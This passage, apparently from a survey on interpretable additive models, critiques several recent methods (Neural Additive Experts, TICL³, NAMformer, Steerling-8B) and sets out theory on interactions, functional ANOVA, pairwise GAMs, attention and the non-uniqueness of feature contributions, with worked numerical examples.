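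The band limits the contribution of a feature but not the effect of changing it. In the toy classifier, "not" could have a narrow band around −0.2, yet deleting it raises the score by 1.9 because the gate for "good" changes too. Reading all the bands together does give a limit. If feature $i$ changes, every other contribution has to stay within its own band, so

$$|\Delta f - \Delta c_i| \le \sum_{j \ne i} \text{width}_j,$$

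where $\Delta f$ is the change in the output, $\Delta c_i$ is the change in the feature's own contribution and $\text{width}_j$ is the width of the band for feature $j$. For "not good", the limit is 2 and the actual difference is 1.7. With dozens of features, the widths could easily add up to more than any effect of interest.

Xiong and colleagues argue that their model is easier to inspect than a GAM with pairwise interactions, because it needs only one plot per feature instead of one per pair. But the plots don't show where in its band a contribution will fall. That depends on the gate, which has a matrix for every ordered pair of features. The design adds about 37,000 parameters to a NAM with 8 features and 4.2 million to one with 90. The gate's use of other features also seems to make the model more accurate, since a version in which each gate used only its own feature performed about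 as well as ordinary additive models.

### How two experts represent a product

Xiong and colleagues prove two results about which functions their design can represent. With one expert per feature, the gate has nothing to choose between, so the design includes every GAM. With enough experts, it can also approximate any continuous GAM with pairwise interactions as closely as desired. The proof of this second result breaks each interaction into products of the form $u(x_i)\,v(x_j)$, and represents each product with two experts for feature $i$:

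1. Choose a constant $C$ larger than any absolute value that $v$ takes.
2. Let one expert output $C\,u(x_i)$ and the other $-C\,u(x_i)$.
3. Let the gate give them scores of $t$ and $-t$, where $t = \operatorname{artanh}(v(x_j)/C)$. The softmax weights are then $\tfrac12(1 + v(x_j)/C)$ and $\tfrac12(1 - v(x_j)/C)$.
4. The difference between the weights is $v(x_j)/C$, so the weighted average is $C\,u(x_i) \cdot v(x_j)/C = u(x_i)\,v(x_j)$.

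For example, let the model's output be $x_i x_j$ with $x_i = 2$, $x_j = 0.6$ and $C = 1$. The experts output 2 and −2, and the gate gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The contribution is $1.6 - 0.4 = 1.2$, which equals $x_i x_j$.

The contributions sum exactly to the correct prediction, but feature $i$ gets the entire 1.2 and feature $j$ gets nothing. Setting either feature to zero would reduce the output from 1.2 to 0, so both matter equally. A reader who relied on the contributions would conclude that feature $j$ had no effect on this prediction.

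Swapping the roles of the two features would change their contributions to 0 and 1.2, and averaging the two versions would make them 0.6 each. The predictions would be the same in all three cases.

The number of experts in this construction depends on how many products it takes to approximate the interactions. Feature $i$ needs one expert for its own curve and two for each product assigned to it, so four experts are enough for a curve and one product. The theorem doesn't limit the number of products, so it doesn't show that four experts are enough for any particular dataset.

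### Moving between separable and context-dependent

The training objective includes a penalty on disagreement among the experts of each feature:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n\,d\,K}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(o_{ik}^{(t)} - \bar{o}_i^{(t)}\bigr)^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training cases and $\bar{o}_i^{(t)}$ is the average output of the experts for feature $i$ in case $t$. If all the experts for a feature give the same output, the gate's weights don't affect the contribution, which then depends only on that feature's value. Raising $\lambda$ therefore moves the model towards a GAM.

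The penalty also affects how the model divides a product of two features between them. If both features have the same distribution, splitting the product evenly incurs half the penalty of assigning it all to one feature, because the penalty squares the differences. If the distributions differ, the split with the smallest penalty depends on how each feature's values are spread out, which need not reflect how much each feature matters.

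To measure how close a trained model is to separable, Xiong and colleagues average the share of each contribution's variation that comes from the feature's own value:

$$\text{Additivity} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[c_i \mid x_i]\bigr)+\delta}{\operatorname{Var}(c_i)+\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. On the house-price data, the score was 0.52 without the penalty, 0.56 at the default setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.90 at $\lambda = 10$ and 1.00 at $\lambda = 100$. At the default setting, then, other features account for more than 40% of the variation in the average contribution.

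The score depends on how the model splits its interactions, even when the predictions are the same. Take the product $x_1x_2$, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. If $x_1$ gets the whole product, its share is 0. The contribution of $x_2$ is then always zero, which counts as a share of 1, so the score is 0.5. If each feature gets half the product, both shares are 0 and so is the score. Adding eight features that the model ignores would raise the first score from 0.5 to 0.9. Correlated features can also inflate the score, because a feature's own value then partly predicts the others.

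Xiong and colleagues prove that, for models that minimise the training objective exactly, the disagreement among experts never increases with $\lambda$ and shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ grows without limit. Additivity therefore approaches 1, but the proof does not rule out a temporary fall, so it does not establish their stated theorem that additivity never falls as $\lambda$ rises. In the house-price experiment, additivity rose at every step across six values of $\lambda$.

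### A new linear rule for every case

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fit a separate linear rule for each new case. Their method, TICL³, uses a tabular foundation model, a pretrained transformer that takes a table of labelled cases as input and predicts new ones without further training. The transformer does not make the final prediction. It provides targets for the linear rules and selects the cases used to fit them:

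1. Run the foundation model on every training case, keeping that case's own label out of the input. This gives each case a set of class probabilities and a vector that represents it.
2. Fit one shared linear model to all these probabilities, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero.
3. For a new case, find the 400 training cases with the most similar vectors.
4. Fit a second linear model to the shared model's errors on those cases, giving more weight to the most similar ones.
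5. Add the two models together and apply the combined rule to the new case.

The contribution of feature $i$ to the score for a class is $W_i(x)\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $W_i(x)$ is the combined coefficient and $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average in the training data. The rest of the score is what the same rule would give a case with average features. Because the rule changes from case to case, this part changes too, so two patients with identical contributions can get different predictions.

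A feature can also affect the prediction when its contribution is zero. Suppose the coefficient for smoking is zero in every rule, but smokers and non-smokers have different neighbours in the training data. The rule for a smoker might start from 0.6 and the rule for an otherwise identical non-smoker from 0.2. Smoking then changes the score by 0.4, yet its contribution is zero for both people. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions leave out each feature's influence on the choice of neighbours and on the fitted coefficients.

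To save time, one of their variants fits local rules around selected training cases in advance and blends them for each new case. It was nearly as accurate as the main version, but every coefficient for the predicted class was zero in 43.8% of cases on real data and 73.3% on synthetic data. In those cases, the sum was still exact, but the changing baseline made up the entire score.

The shared model in TICL³ largely prevents such empty explanations. On ten datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues compared TICL³ with a version that had only the local model. The local-only version was slightly more accurate, at 90.2% compared with 89.9%, but it gave a nonzero explanation for only 68% of cases, while TICL³ gave one for every case.

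TICL³ adds up scores on the probability scale, so a total can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The method clips such totals to 0 or 1, then rescales the totals for all classes to sum to 1. The contributions therefore add up to the uncorrected total, which may differ from the probability the user sees.

### Single-feature curves alongside a transformer

Another option is to keep the separable curves of a NAM and put all the interactions into one extra term. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, do this in a model called NAMformer:

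$$g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i(x_i) + G(x_1, \dots, x_d).$$

NAMformer computes $G$ with a transformer for tabular data, which converts each feature into an embedding and then mixes the embeddings in later layers. It computes each $c_i$ with a one-layer network that receives the feature's embedding before any mixing. In a comparison with the plain transformer, these one-layer networks added fewer than 5,000 parameters on each dataset, and predictive performance was about the same. Because $G$ depends on all the features jointly, the model is not a sum over single features.

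Without a further restriction, $G$ could make the whole prediction while the curves stayed flat. Thielmann and colleagues prevent this by applying feature dropout to $G$ as well as to the curves, so the curves sometimes have to predict the outcome without $G$. They want each curve to match the feature's marginal effect, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]$, which is the average outcome among cases with that value of the feature.

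Thielmann and colleagues derive a limit on how far a curve can be from the marginal effect. Let $R$ be the training loss averaged over all dropout patterns, and $p$ the probability that dropout deletes everything except the baseline and $c_i$. Because losses are never negative, the loss with only those two terms is at most $R/p$. The curve's error relative to the marginal effect cannot exceed that loss, so it is also at most $R/p$.

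This limit is extremely loose in practice. Thielmann and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1 in their simulations. With eight features and independent deletions, that rate makes $p$ about nine in a billion, so the limit is more than 100 million times $R$. They obtain a much tighter limit of $2R$ by assuming that the loss is evenly distributed over the dropout patterns. But this is equivalent to assuming that $c_i$ alone has a loss of $(2-p)R$, which is almost the same as the conclusion. The proof therefore gives little assurance that training will recover the marginal effects.

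When features are correlated, even a perfectly recovered marginal effect differs from the shape function of a GAM. For example, if a table lists height in both centimetres and inches, each column's marginal effect is the full effect of height. The two curves together count that effect twice, so $G$ must subtract it once. Changing a feature's value changes the contribution from its own curve by a known amount, but it also changes $G$, which the curves do not show.

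### Sums over concepts instead of words

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, computes its outputs as exact sums, but the terms are concepts rather than input features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. The model generates text by filling in masked tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a transformer reads the available text and produces a vector $h$. A concept module then splits this vector into three parts:

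$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

The first sum covers more than 33,000 known concepts, such as a topic or a tone of writing. Each has a learned vector $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second sum covers about three times as many concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains of $h$ after both sums are subtracted.

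The final layer is linear, so the score for an output token $y$ is the dot product of $h$ and a vector $W_y$. Known concept $i$ therefore contributes exactly $k_i K_i^\top W_y$ to the score. The concept's contributions to the scores of all possible output tokens form its contribution vector.

The sum would be exact even for random concept vectors with random activations, because the residual absorbs every error. If someone sets a concept's activation to zero and recalculates the residual from its definition, the residual grows by exactly the missing amount and no score changes. The contribution predicts the effect of removing the concept only if the residual stays at its old value.

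The contributions can be informative only because of how Guide Labs trained the model. One part of the training objective pushes the activations of known concepts to match labels that another model assigned to short passages. Other parts train the unlabelled concepts to reconstruct what the known ones leave out, without duplicating them. Guide Labs also randomly deleted the residual during training, which discourages the model from relying on it. In the later stages of training, the model could use at most 32 known and 128 unlabelled concepts at each position. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual entirely, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

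The share of a score that goes through the concepts is the sum of the absolute sizes of the known and unlabelled parts, divided by that same sum plus the absolute size of the residual. It averaged 0.876 for the base model. This figure includes concepts that had no human description during training, and it can be high even when the residual supplies much of the score, because the known and unlabelled parts can cancel. For example, if the known concepts contribute 5, the unlabelled ones −4 and the residual 1, the measure is 0.9, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

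Interventions before the concept module gave mixed results. After the main phase of training, Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the transformer's internal state, which should have activated that concept. For about a third of the concepts they tested, the activation stayed near zero however large they made the added vector. They then trained the model specifically to respond to such changes. The average rating for how clearly the intended concept appeared in the text, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.07 at the end of the main phase and 1.25 for the finished base model.

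### What the concept module costs

The concept module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues expect its share to fall below 1% in the largest models if the list of concepts stays the same. The share falls because the module grows in proportion to the transformer's width, while the transformer itself grows with the square of its width.

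Madsen and colleagues also trained small models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. They conclude that the module causes a small, fixed shift in the scaling exponents, which describe how quickly the loss falls as computing power grows, rather than a penalty that increases with scale. In the type of model used for Steerling, the exponent was −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it, so the loss fell faster with the module. They attribute this to the smallest models, in which the concept list takes up most of the parameters. The result is good evidence that the module's handicap shrinks as models grow, but it does not show how large the handicap is at 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 2.72.

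At full size, the comparison is with other developers' models. The table gives average scores on two sets of benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Base version, seven benchmarks | Instruction-tuned version, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
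| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other models, and the instruction-tuned version about 26% below. Neither gap measures how much the concept module lowers the score, because the other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power, as well as different data. Measuring that would require a model of the same size, trained on the same data without the module.

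### From concepts back to words

Suppose Steerling-8B predicts the word "guilty" and a concept for criminal trials contributes heavily to the sum. The sum does not show which words in the prompt activated that concept. The transformer computes every activation from all the text available at that position, as opaquely as any other language model. A classifier like the one in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* can instead add up one contribution per word, but if a transformer computes those contributions, each can still depend on every other word.

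Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients to find out which words mattered. Their reference input is the mask token, which is a better choice than an arbitrary blank input because the model learned during training to treat it as missing information. However, integrated gradients also uses the model's gradients at points between the mask and the actual word, and the model was never trained on these intermediate inputs.

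The resulting scores can also differ from the quantity they are meant to measure. Madsen and colleagues define a word's influence as the change in the output when the mask replaces it. In the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example, with zero standing for a masked input, masking either input lowers the output by 1, but integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller one.

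## Theory: what a sum over features can represent

How much accuracy a separable model loses by leaving out interactions depends on the function and on which combinations of inputs are common.

### The product of two features

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $y = x_1x_2$. When $x_1$ is +1, $y$ is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages zero. The same is true when $x_1$ is −1, and for both values of $x_2$. Neither feature alone helps predict $y$, although together they determine it. The additive fit with the smallest squared error is therefore zero for every input, and a larger additive network would do no better.

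Most interactions come with some single-feature effects. Take $y = x_1 + x_2 + a\,x_1x_2$. The three terms are uncorrelated, with variances of 1, 1 and $a^2$. The best additive fit is $x_1 + x_2$, which explains a share of $2/(2+a^2)$ of the variance. That is two thirds at $a=1$ and one third at $a=2$. For $a=1$, the four cases are:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
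| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Here $y$ is high only when both features are +1, so it is a rescaled logical AND. Setting $a=-1$ gives OR. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that AND and OR both consist of single-feature effects plus the interaction found in XOR ("one or the other but not both").

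An additive classifier can leave variance unexplained and still make no mistakes. The sum $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is positive only when both features are +1, so it classifies AND correctly in all four cases. No additive classifier can do this for XOR. In any additive model, the totals for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) have the same sum as the totals for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). For XOR, the first two totals must be negative and the other two positive, so at least one of the four classifications must be wrong.

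### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The functional ANOVA decomposition (short for "analysis of variance") extends this calculation to other functions. It splits $f$ into one term for every subset of the features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f_S(x_S).$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $x_S$ contains the values of the features in $S$. The term $f_\emptyset$ is a constant, $f_i$ depends only on feature $i$, and $f_{ij}$ depends only on features $i$ and $j$.

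Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, describe how to calculate the terms when the features are independent. For each subset, take the average of $f$ given the values of those features, then subtract the terms for all smaller subsets:

$$f_\emptyset = \mathbb{E}[f], \qquad f_i = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - f_\emptyset, \qquad f_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i - f_j - f_\emptyset.$$

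If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of $f$. The best separable model is then the sum of $f_\emptyset$ and the single-feature terms, and it loses the variance of all the other terms. With ten features, it keeps 11 of 1,024 terms. Those 11 may still account for nearly all of the variance, because the others can be tiny.

The result also depends on the range of the inputs. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of being +1 or −1. The product $x_1x_2$ then has the single-feature terms $\tfrac12(x_1-\tfrac12)$ and $\tfrac12(x_2-\tfrac12)$, with a variance of 1/48 each. The interaction is $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$, with a variance of 1/144. An additive model can therefore explain six sevenths of the product's variance, compared with none when the inputs are +1 or −1. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction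 Effects* (2020) states that a product is a pure interaction only if its features are uncorrelated and average zero.

For positive features, taking the logarithm of the product removes the interaction, since $\log(x_1x_2) = \log x_1 + \log x_2$. A GAM with a logarithmic link can therefore represent the product exactly.

### Correlated features

When features are correlated, a separable model can imitate part of an interaction. The following identity shows how:

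$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(x_1^2 + x_2^2\bigr) - \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The first part is a sum of two curves. The second part is small when the features have similar values, so a model that leaves it out can still be accurate. If both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the best additive fit explains $4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)^2$ of the product's variance. This share is 0% for independent features, 64% at a correlation of 0.5 and 99% at 0.9.

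The imitation fails when someone changes only one feature. At a correlation of 0.9, the best additive fit predicts 0.9 for both (1, 1), where the product is 1, and (−1, 1), where the product is −1. Inputs like (−1, 1) are rare, so this error barely affects the model's accuracy. The contributions describe the additive model correctly, but they would badly mislead a reader about the effect of changing $x_1$ in the world.

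Correlation between two features helps an additive model fit their product only if the curves can vary. If each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the squares are constant, and an additive model explains none of the product's variance, however strong the correlation.

The baseline depends on the correlation too. *The SKIM-FA Kernel* (2021) gives the example of a weight-loss drug that reduces body mass index by $100x_1x_2 - 50$ per cent, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standardised measures of exercise and protein consumption. With a correlation of 0.9, the average reduction is 40 per cent. Treating the features as independent would give an average reduction of −50 per cent, which would mean that the drug makes people heavier.

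### Adding terms for pairs

The most direct remedy for missing interactions is to give some pairs of features their own terms. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, call the result a GA²M:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = b + \sum_i c_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in P} c_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where $P$ is the set of selected pairs. The difficulty is choosing them. There are $d(d-1)/2$ candidates, or 4,950 for 100 features, and fitting a detailed term for each would take too long. Lou and colleagues therefore rank the candidates with a quick test called FAST:

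1. Fit the single-feature curves and compute the residuals, the errors that remain.
2. For a pair of features, choose one cut point on each. The two cuts divide the cases into four quadrants.
3. Predict the average residual in each quadrant, and record how much this reduces the squared error.
4. Try all combinations of cut points, and use the largest reduction as the pair's score.
5. Fit detailed terms for the highest-scoring pairs to the residuals, keeping the single-feature curves fixed.

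The reduction in step 3 is $\sum_q S_q^2/N_q$, where $S_q$ is the sum of the residuals in quadrant $q$ and $N_q$ is the number of cases there. FAST keeps running totals of both, so it doesn't have to reread the data for every combination of cuts. For $y = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, the residuals are +2 in two quadrants and −2 in the other two, so this crude model removes all the remaining error. For a pair that doesn't interact, the quadrant averages are close to zero.

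Lou and colleagues tested FAST on an artificial function of ten features with 11 interacting pairs. With 10,000 cases, FAST ranked ten of the interacting pairs at the top but placed a pair that doesn't interact above the eleventh. It took about ten seconds, including the time to fit the curves, while a more accurate method took almost a week. FAST did much worse with 100 features and 1,000 interactions of various sizes, where it needed around a million cases to rank the pairs reasonably well.

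Correlation between features can also produce false pairs. If $x_3$ is nearly a copy of $x_2$, an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ looks much like one between $x_1$ and $x_3$. In a test of this problem, FAST selected a false pair, but that pair's weight shrank quickly once the model fitted the true and false pairs together.

A GA²M cannot represent some interactions even when it includes every pair of features. Suppose the target is the product $x_1x_2x_3$, where the features are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The product averages zero whatever values any two of the features take, so the best GA²M predicts zero everywhere, as the separable model did for two features.

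### Who gets the credit for a pair

A GA²M does not give one contribution per feature, because a pair term belongs to neither feature alone. For example, $y = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ equals 4 at the input (1, 1). Each feature contributes 1, and the pair contributes the remaining 2.

Shapley values split the pair term's value of 2 evenly. Herren and colleagues show that, for independent features, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is its own ANOVA term plus half of every pair term that includes it, a third of every such three-way term, and so on. At (1, 1), each feature gets 2. If $x_1$ changes to −1, the output falls to −2 and the scores become −2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so the score for $x_2$ drops by 2 although its value is the same. Any rule that divides pair terms among single features, including the one that Neural Additive Experts learn during training, makes a feature's contribution depend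 on the values of other features.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, suggest comparing a GAM's accuracy with the original model's before relying on Shapley values. If the GAM is as accurate, they argue, people can generally trust the Shapley values for that dataset, because there is little interaction between features for the values to obscure.

This check is weaker when features are correlated. Enouen and Liu prove that GAMs can then represent functions that have interactions under their version of the ANOVA decomposition, which averages over the correlated data. For example, a GAM fits $x_1 + x_2$ perfectly, but if the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley value of $x_1$ based on these averages is $1.4x_1 - 0.4x_2$. This value depends on $x_2$ even though the function has no interaction in the ordinary sense.

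### The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem

A famous theorem from 1957 might seem to make interactions unnecessary. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that addition and continuous functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of $d$ features, as long as each feature stays within a fixed range:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \sum_{q=0}^{2d} \Phi_q\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_{qi}(x_i)\Bigr).$$

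Each inner sum is separable, but the outer functions $\Phi_q$ are nonlinear and mix the features together. The product of two features has a simple representation of this kind:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, the two terms are 4 and −1, which add up to 3. Neither term can be attributed to a single feature, because squaring $x_1+x_2$ produces the cross term $2x_1x_2$. The formula still contains the interaction, but in the outer functions.

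If all the outer functions were linear, the expression would reduce to one curve per feature. A GAM with a link function has a single outer function, the inverse of the link. Undoing that function recovers a sum, as with $x_1x_2 = \exp(\log x_1 + \log x_2)$ for positive features. With several different outer functions, there is generally no single scale on which the features add up. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which stack layers of learned one-variable functions, have the same problem. Only a network with a single layer is a GAM.

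### Repeated words and softmax attention

In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) ask whether a transformer can represent an additive function. They consider a classifier that should give a text of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the log-odds $b + w_1(t_1) + \dots + w_n(t_n)$, where a token's weight may depend on its position.

Their proof uses texts that repeat one token. Suppose "good" has a weight of 0.9 in every position and the baseline is zero. An additive model must then give "good" a score of 0.9, "good good" 1.8 and "good good good" 2.7. In a transformer without positional embeddings, which are vectors that mark each token's place in the text, the following happens instead:

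1. Every copy of "good" starts with the same vector. The attention layer therefore computes the same value vector $v$ for each copy, and the same attention score.
2. The softmax function turns $k$ equal scores into $k$ weights of $1/k$.
3. The attention output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $k \cdot \frac1k v = v$, whatever the number of copies.
4. The rest of the network receives $v$ and the original vector for "good". Both are the same for every $k$, so the score is too.

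The contradiction arises for any token with a nonzero weight in some position after the first. Such a transformer can therefore match an additive function only if the function is constant or depends on the first token alone.

More layers don't help. After the first layer, all the copies still have identical vectors, and these vectors are the same for every length of text, so the same argument applies to the second layer and every later one. It also applies to models like GPT-2, in which each token can use only itself and earlier tokens. The third copy then averages three identical vectors instead of $k$, with the same result.

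### How far the theorem reaches

The proof applies only to texts in which nothing distinguishes one copy from another. Real transformers usually have positional embeddings, and BERT also places a special token at the start of every text. Leemann and colleagues argue that these additions make little practical difference. They conclude that a network of reasonable size could not recover a sum, because the layers after attention would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with their length.

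That argument doesn't hold up, because the network can calculate the sum without memorising individual texts. Let attention weight all tokens equally. Give the start token the value vector $(1, 0)$ and each word the value vector $(0, w)$, where $w$ is its weight. For a text of $n$ words whose weights sum to $S$, the attention output is

$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{n+1},\ \frac{S}{n+1}\Bigr).$$

Dividing the second number by the first gives $S$. For example, three copies of "good" produce $(0.25, 0.675)$, and $0.675/0.25 = 2.7$. The following layers can approximate this division as closely as needed for texts up to a fixed length. A positional embedding that marks the first word would work equally well. The impossibility result is therefore correct for the simplified transformer but does not extend to common ones.

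Experiments by Leemann and colleagues suggest that training often doesn't find such a solution. They generated texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, with labels that followed an additive rule. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models, all with positional embeddings, and tested them on repetitions of the word "perfect". The models' scores hardly changed with the number of repetitions, and adding layers made no difference. An ordinary fully connected network did learn the additive rule. Texts of one repeated word would almost never occur in the training data, so the test is better evidence of poor extrapolation than of an inability to fit additive data.

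The theorem also doesn't apply to tables, because every row has the same number of features, $d$. If the value vector for each feature contains its contribution $c_i(x_i)$, equal attention weights give $\frac1d\sum_i c_i(x_i)$, and the next layer can multiply by the constant $d$ to get the sum.

The theorem also does not rule out transformers with additive output heads, which score each token separately and add up the scores. Leemann and colleagues analyse classifiers that predict from a single token's final vector. With an additive head, $k$ identical copies have $k$ identical scores, so the total grows with $k$, as it should.

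### Two scores for each token

Leemann and colleagues propose a different simple model for explaining transformers, SLALOM, which imitates softmax attention. Each token $\tau$ has a value $v(\tau)$ and an importance $s(\tau)$, and the log-odds are a weighted average of the values:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

Suppose "the" has a value of 0.5 and "awful" a value of −2, and the importance of "awful" is $\log 9$ higher than that of "the". In "the awful", "the" gets a weight of 0.1 and "awful" a weight of 0.9, so the score is $0.05 - 1.8 = -1.75$. On its own, "the" is mildly positive, but a more important word easily outweighs it. Leemann and colleagues found this pattern for "the" when they explained a film review.

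If a model follows SLALOM exactly, $2m-1$ queries are enough to calculate all its scores for a vocabulary of $m$ tokens. The output for a text with one token is that token's value. The output for a text with two tokens of different values then determines their weights. In the example, the weight of "awful" is $(-1.75-0.5)/(-2-0.5) = 0.9$, and the difference in importance is $\log(0.9/0.1) = \log 9$. Real transformers follow SLALOM only approximately, which makes this calculation numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to thousands of model outputs instead.

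They then removed up to ten random tokens from real texts and used several explanation methods to predict how the transformer's output would change. The version of SLALOM designed for this task had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. On a benchmark that considered only the ranking of the tokens, SLALOM and SHAP performed about equally well.

SLALOM cannot represent the negation example because its score is a weighted average of the values. If "good" is positive and "not good" is negative, "not" must have a negative value. Since "bad" is also negative, "not bad" cannot be positive.

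The products $\alpha_i v(t_i)$ are also context-dependent contributions, and they add up exactly to the score. In "the awful", they are 0.05 and −1.8. Removing "awful" raises the score by 2.25 rather than 1.8, from −1.75 to 0.5, because "the" then has all the weight. Removing "the" lowers the score by 0.25, five times its contribution.

Leemann and colleagues rank tokens by $v(t_i)\,e^{s(t_i)}$, which they derive from the effect of slightly reducing a token's presence. However, their derivation gives $\alpha_i\,(v(t_i) - F(t))$ for that effect, and the two formulas are guaranteed to produce the same ranking only when $F(t)$, the score of the whole text, is zero. For "the awful", the correct formula gives 0.225 for "the" and −0.225 for "awful", so the two words matter equally for small changes, whereas $v(t_i)\,e^{s(t_i)}$ makes "awful" 36 times as important as "the".

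## Theory: when the contributions are uniquely determined

Two additive models can make the same prediction for every input even though their feature contributions differ. This is always possible with context-dependent sums, because any split of the total adds up to the same prediction. The contributions of separable models can differ much less. Suppose two separable models make the same prediction for every combination of feature values. If every feature except age stays fixed, the rest of each sum is constant, so the two age curves can differ only by a constant.

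That argument assumes a single output, no terms for pairs of features, and agreement on every combination of feature values. Many models in use violate at least one of these assumptions, which makes their contributions ambiguous in more serious ways.

### Constants and the reference data

Centring prevents constants from being moved between curves. If two age curves differ only by a constant and both average zero, they must be identical. However, the average depends on which people it covers.

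Suppose a hospital's model adds 0.03 to the log-odds for each year of age. If the patients used for centring have an average age of 50, a 70-year-old gets a contribution of +0.6. If the centring patients instead come from a geriatric ward with an average age of 75, the same 70-year-old gets −0.15 and the baseline is 0.75 higher, so the predicted risk is the same. But age appears to raise the risk in the first case and lower it in the second.

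Both statements are correct, relative to different groups. Comparisons between patients do not depend on the reference group, since a 70-year-old's age contribution exceeds a 60-year-old's by 0.3 with either one. But a single contribution is meaningful only if the reader knows the reference data.

### Several classes

A multiclass additive model has one curve for each combination of feature and class. Adding the same number to every entry of a contribution vector leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, point out that this number can vary with the feature's value. For example, adding the same function of altitude to every class's altitude curve doesn't change the predictions, whatever the function is. They illustrate this with six versions of a three-class model that make identical predictions,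 even though the curves all rise in one version, all fall in another and oscillate in a third.

Centring the contributions does not make them unique, because the function added to every class can average zero. Only the differences between classes are uniquely determined. Suppose that moving from low to high altitude changes the contributions to spruce, pine and larch by 2, 1 and 0. Changes of −1, −2 and −3 would give the same predictions. In both versions, the move multiplies the odds of spruce against pine by $e$, about 2.72.

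A common remedy is to choose a base class and set its curves to zero, so that every other curve shows log-odds relative to that class. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tried this on almost four million US births from 2011. The classes were survival, ten leading causes of death, and all other causes of death. With survival as the base class, the curves for all 11 kinds of death fell as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the risks did not differ more by cause. The curves were correct, but they showed each risk relative to survival, which is much less likely for very small babies.

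Their own remedy, additive post-processing for interpretability (API), chooses the added function so that each curve moves in the same direction as its class's probability:

1. For each value of a feature, take the cases with that value and calculate how a small increase in the feature would change the log-probability of each class, on average.
2. Find the shifts that make every class's curve rise or fall along with this average.
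3. Among these, choose the shift that makes the curves as smooth as possible.

Step 2 always has a solution. When one feature changes, the more a class's contribution rises, the larger the factor by which its probability grows. A single cut-off therefore separates the classes that become more likely from those that become less likely, and the shift moves this cut-off to zero. After API, the birth records showed that the smallest babies were less likely to die in accidents, and that deaths from congenital malformations peaked at a birthweight of about 1.5 kilograms.

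The curves point in the right direction only on average. In the forest example, if a plot's probabilities at low altitude are 0.8 for spruce, 0.1 for pine and 0.1 for larch, the probability of pine falls to 0.04 at high altitude. If they are 0.1 for spruce, 0.1 for pine and 0.8 for larch, the probability of pine rises to 0.15. No single altitude curve for pine can point in the right direction for both plots.

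### Concurvity

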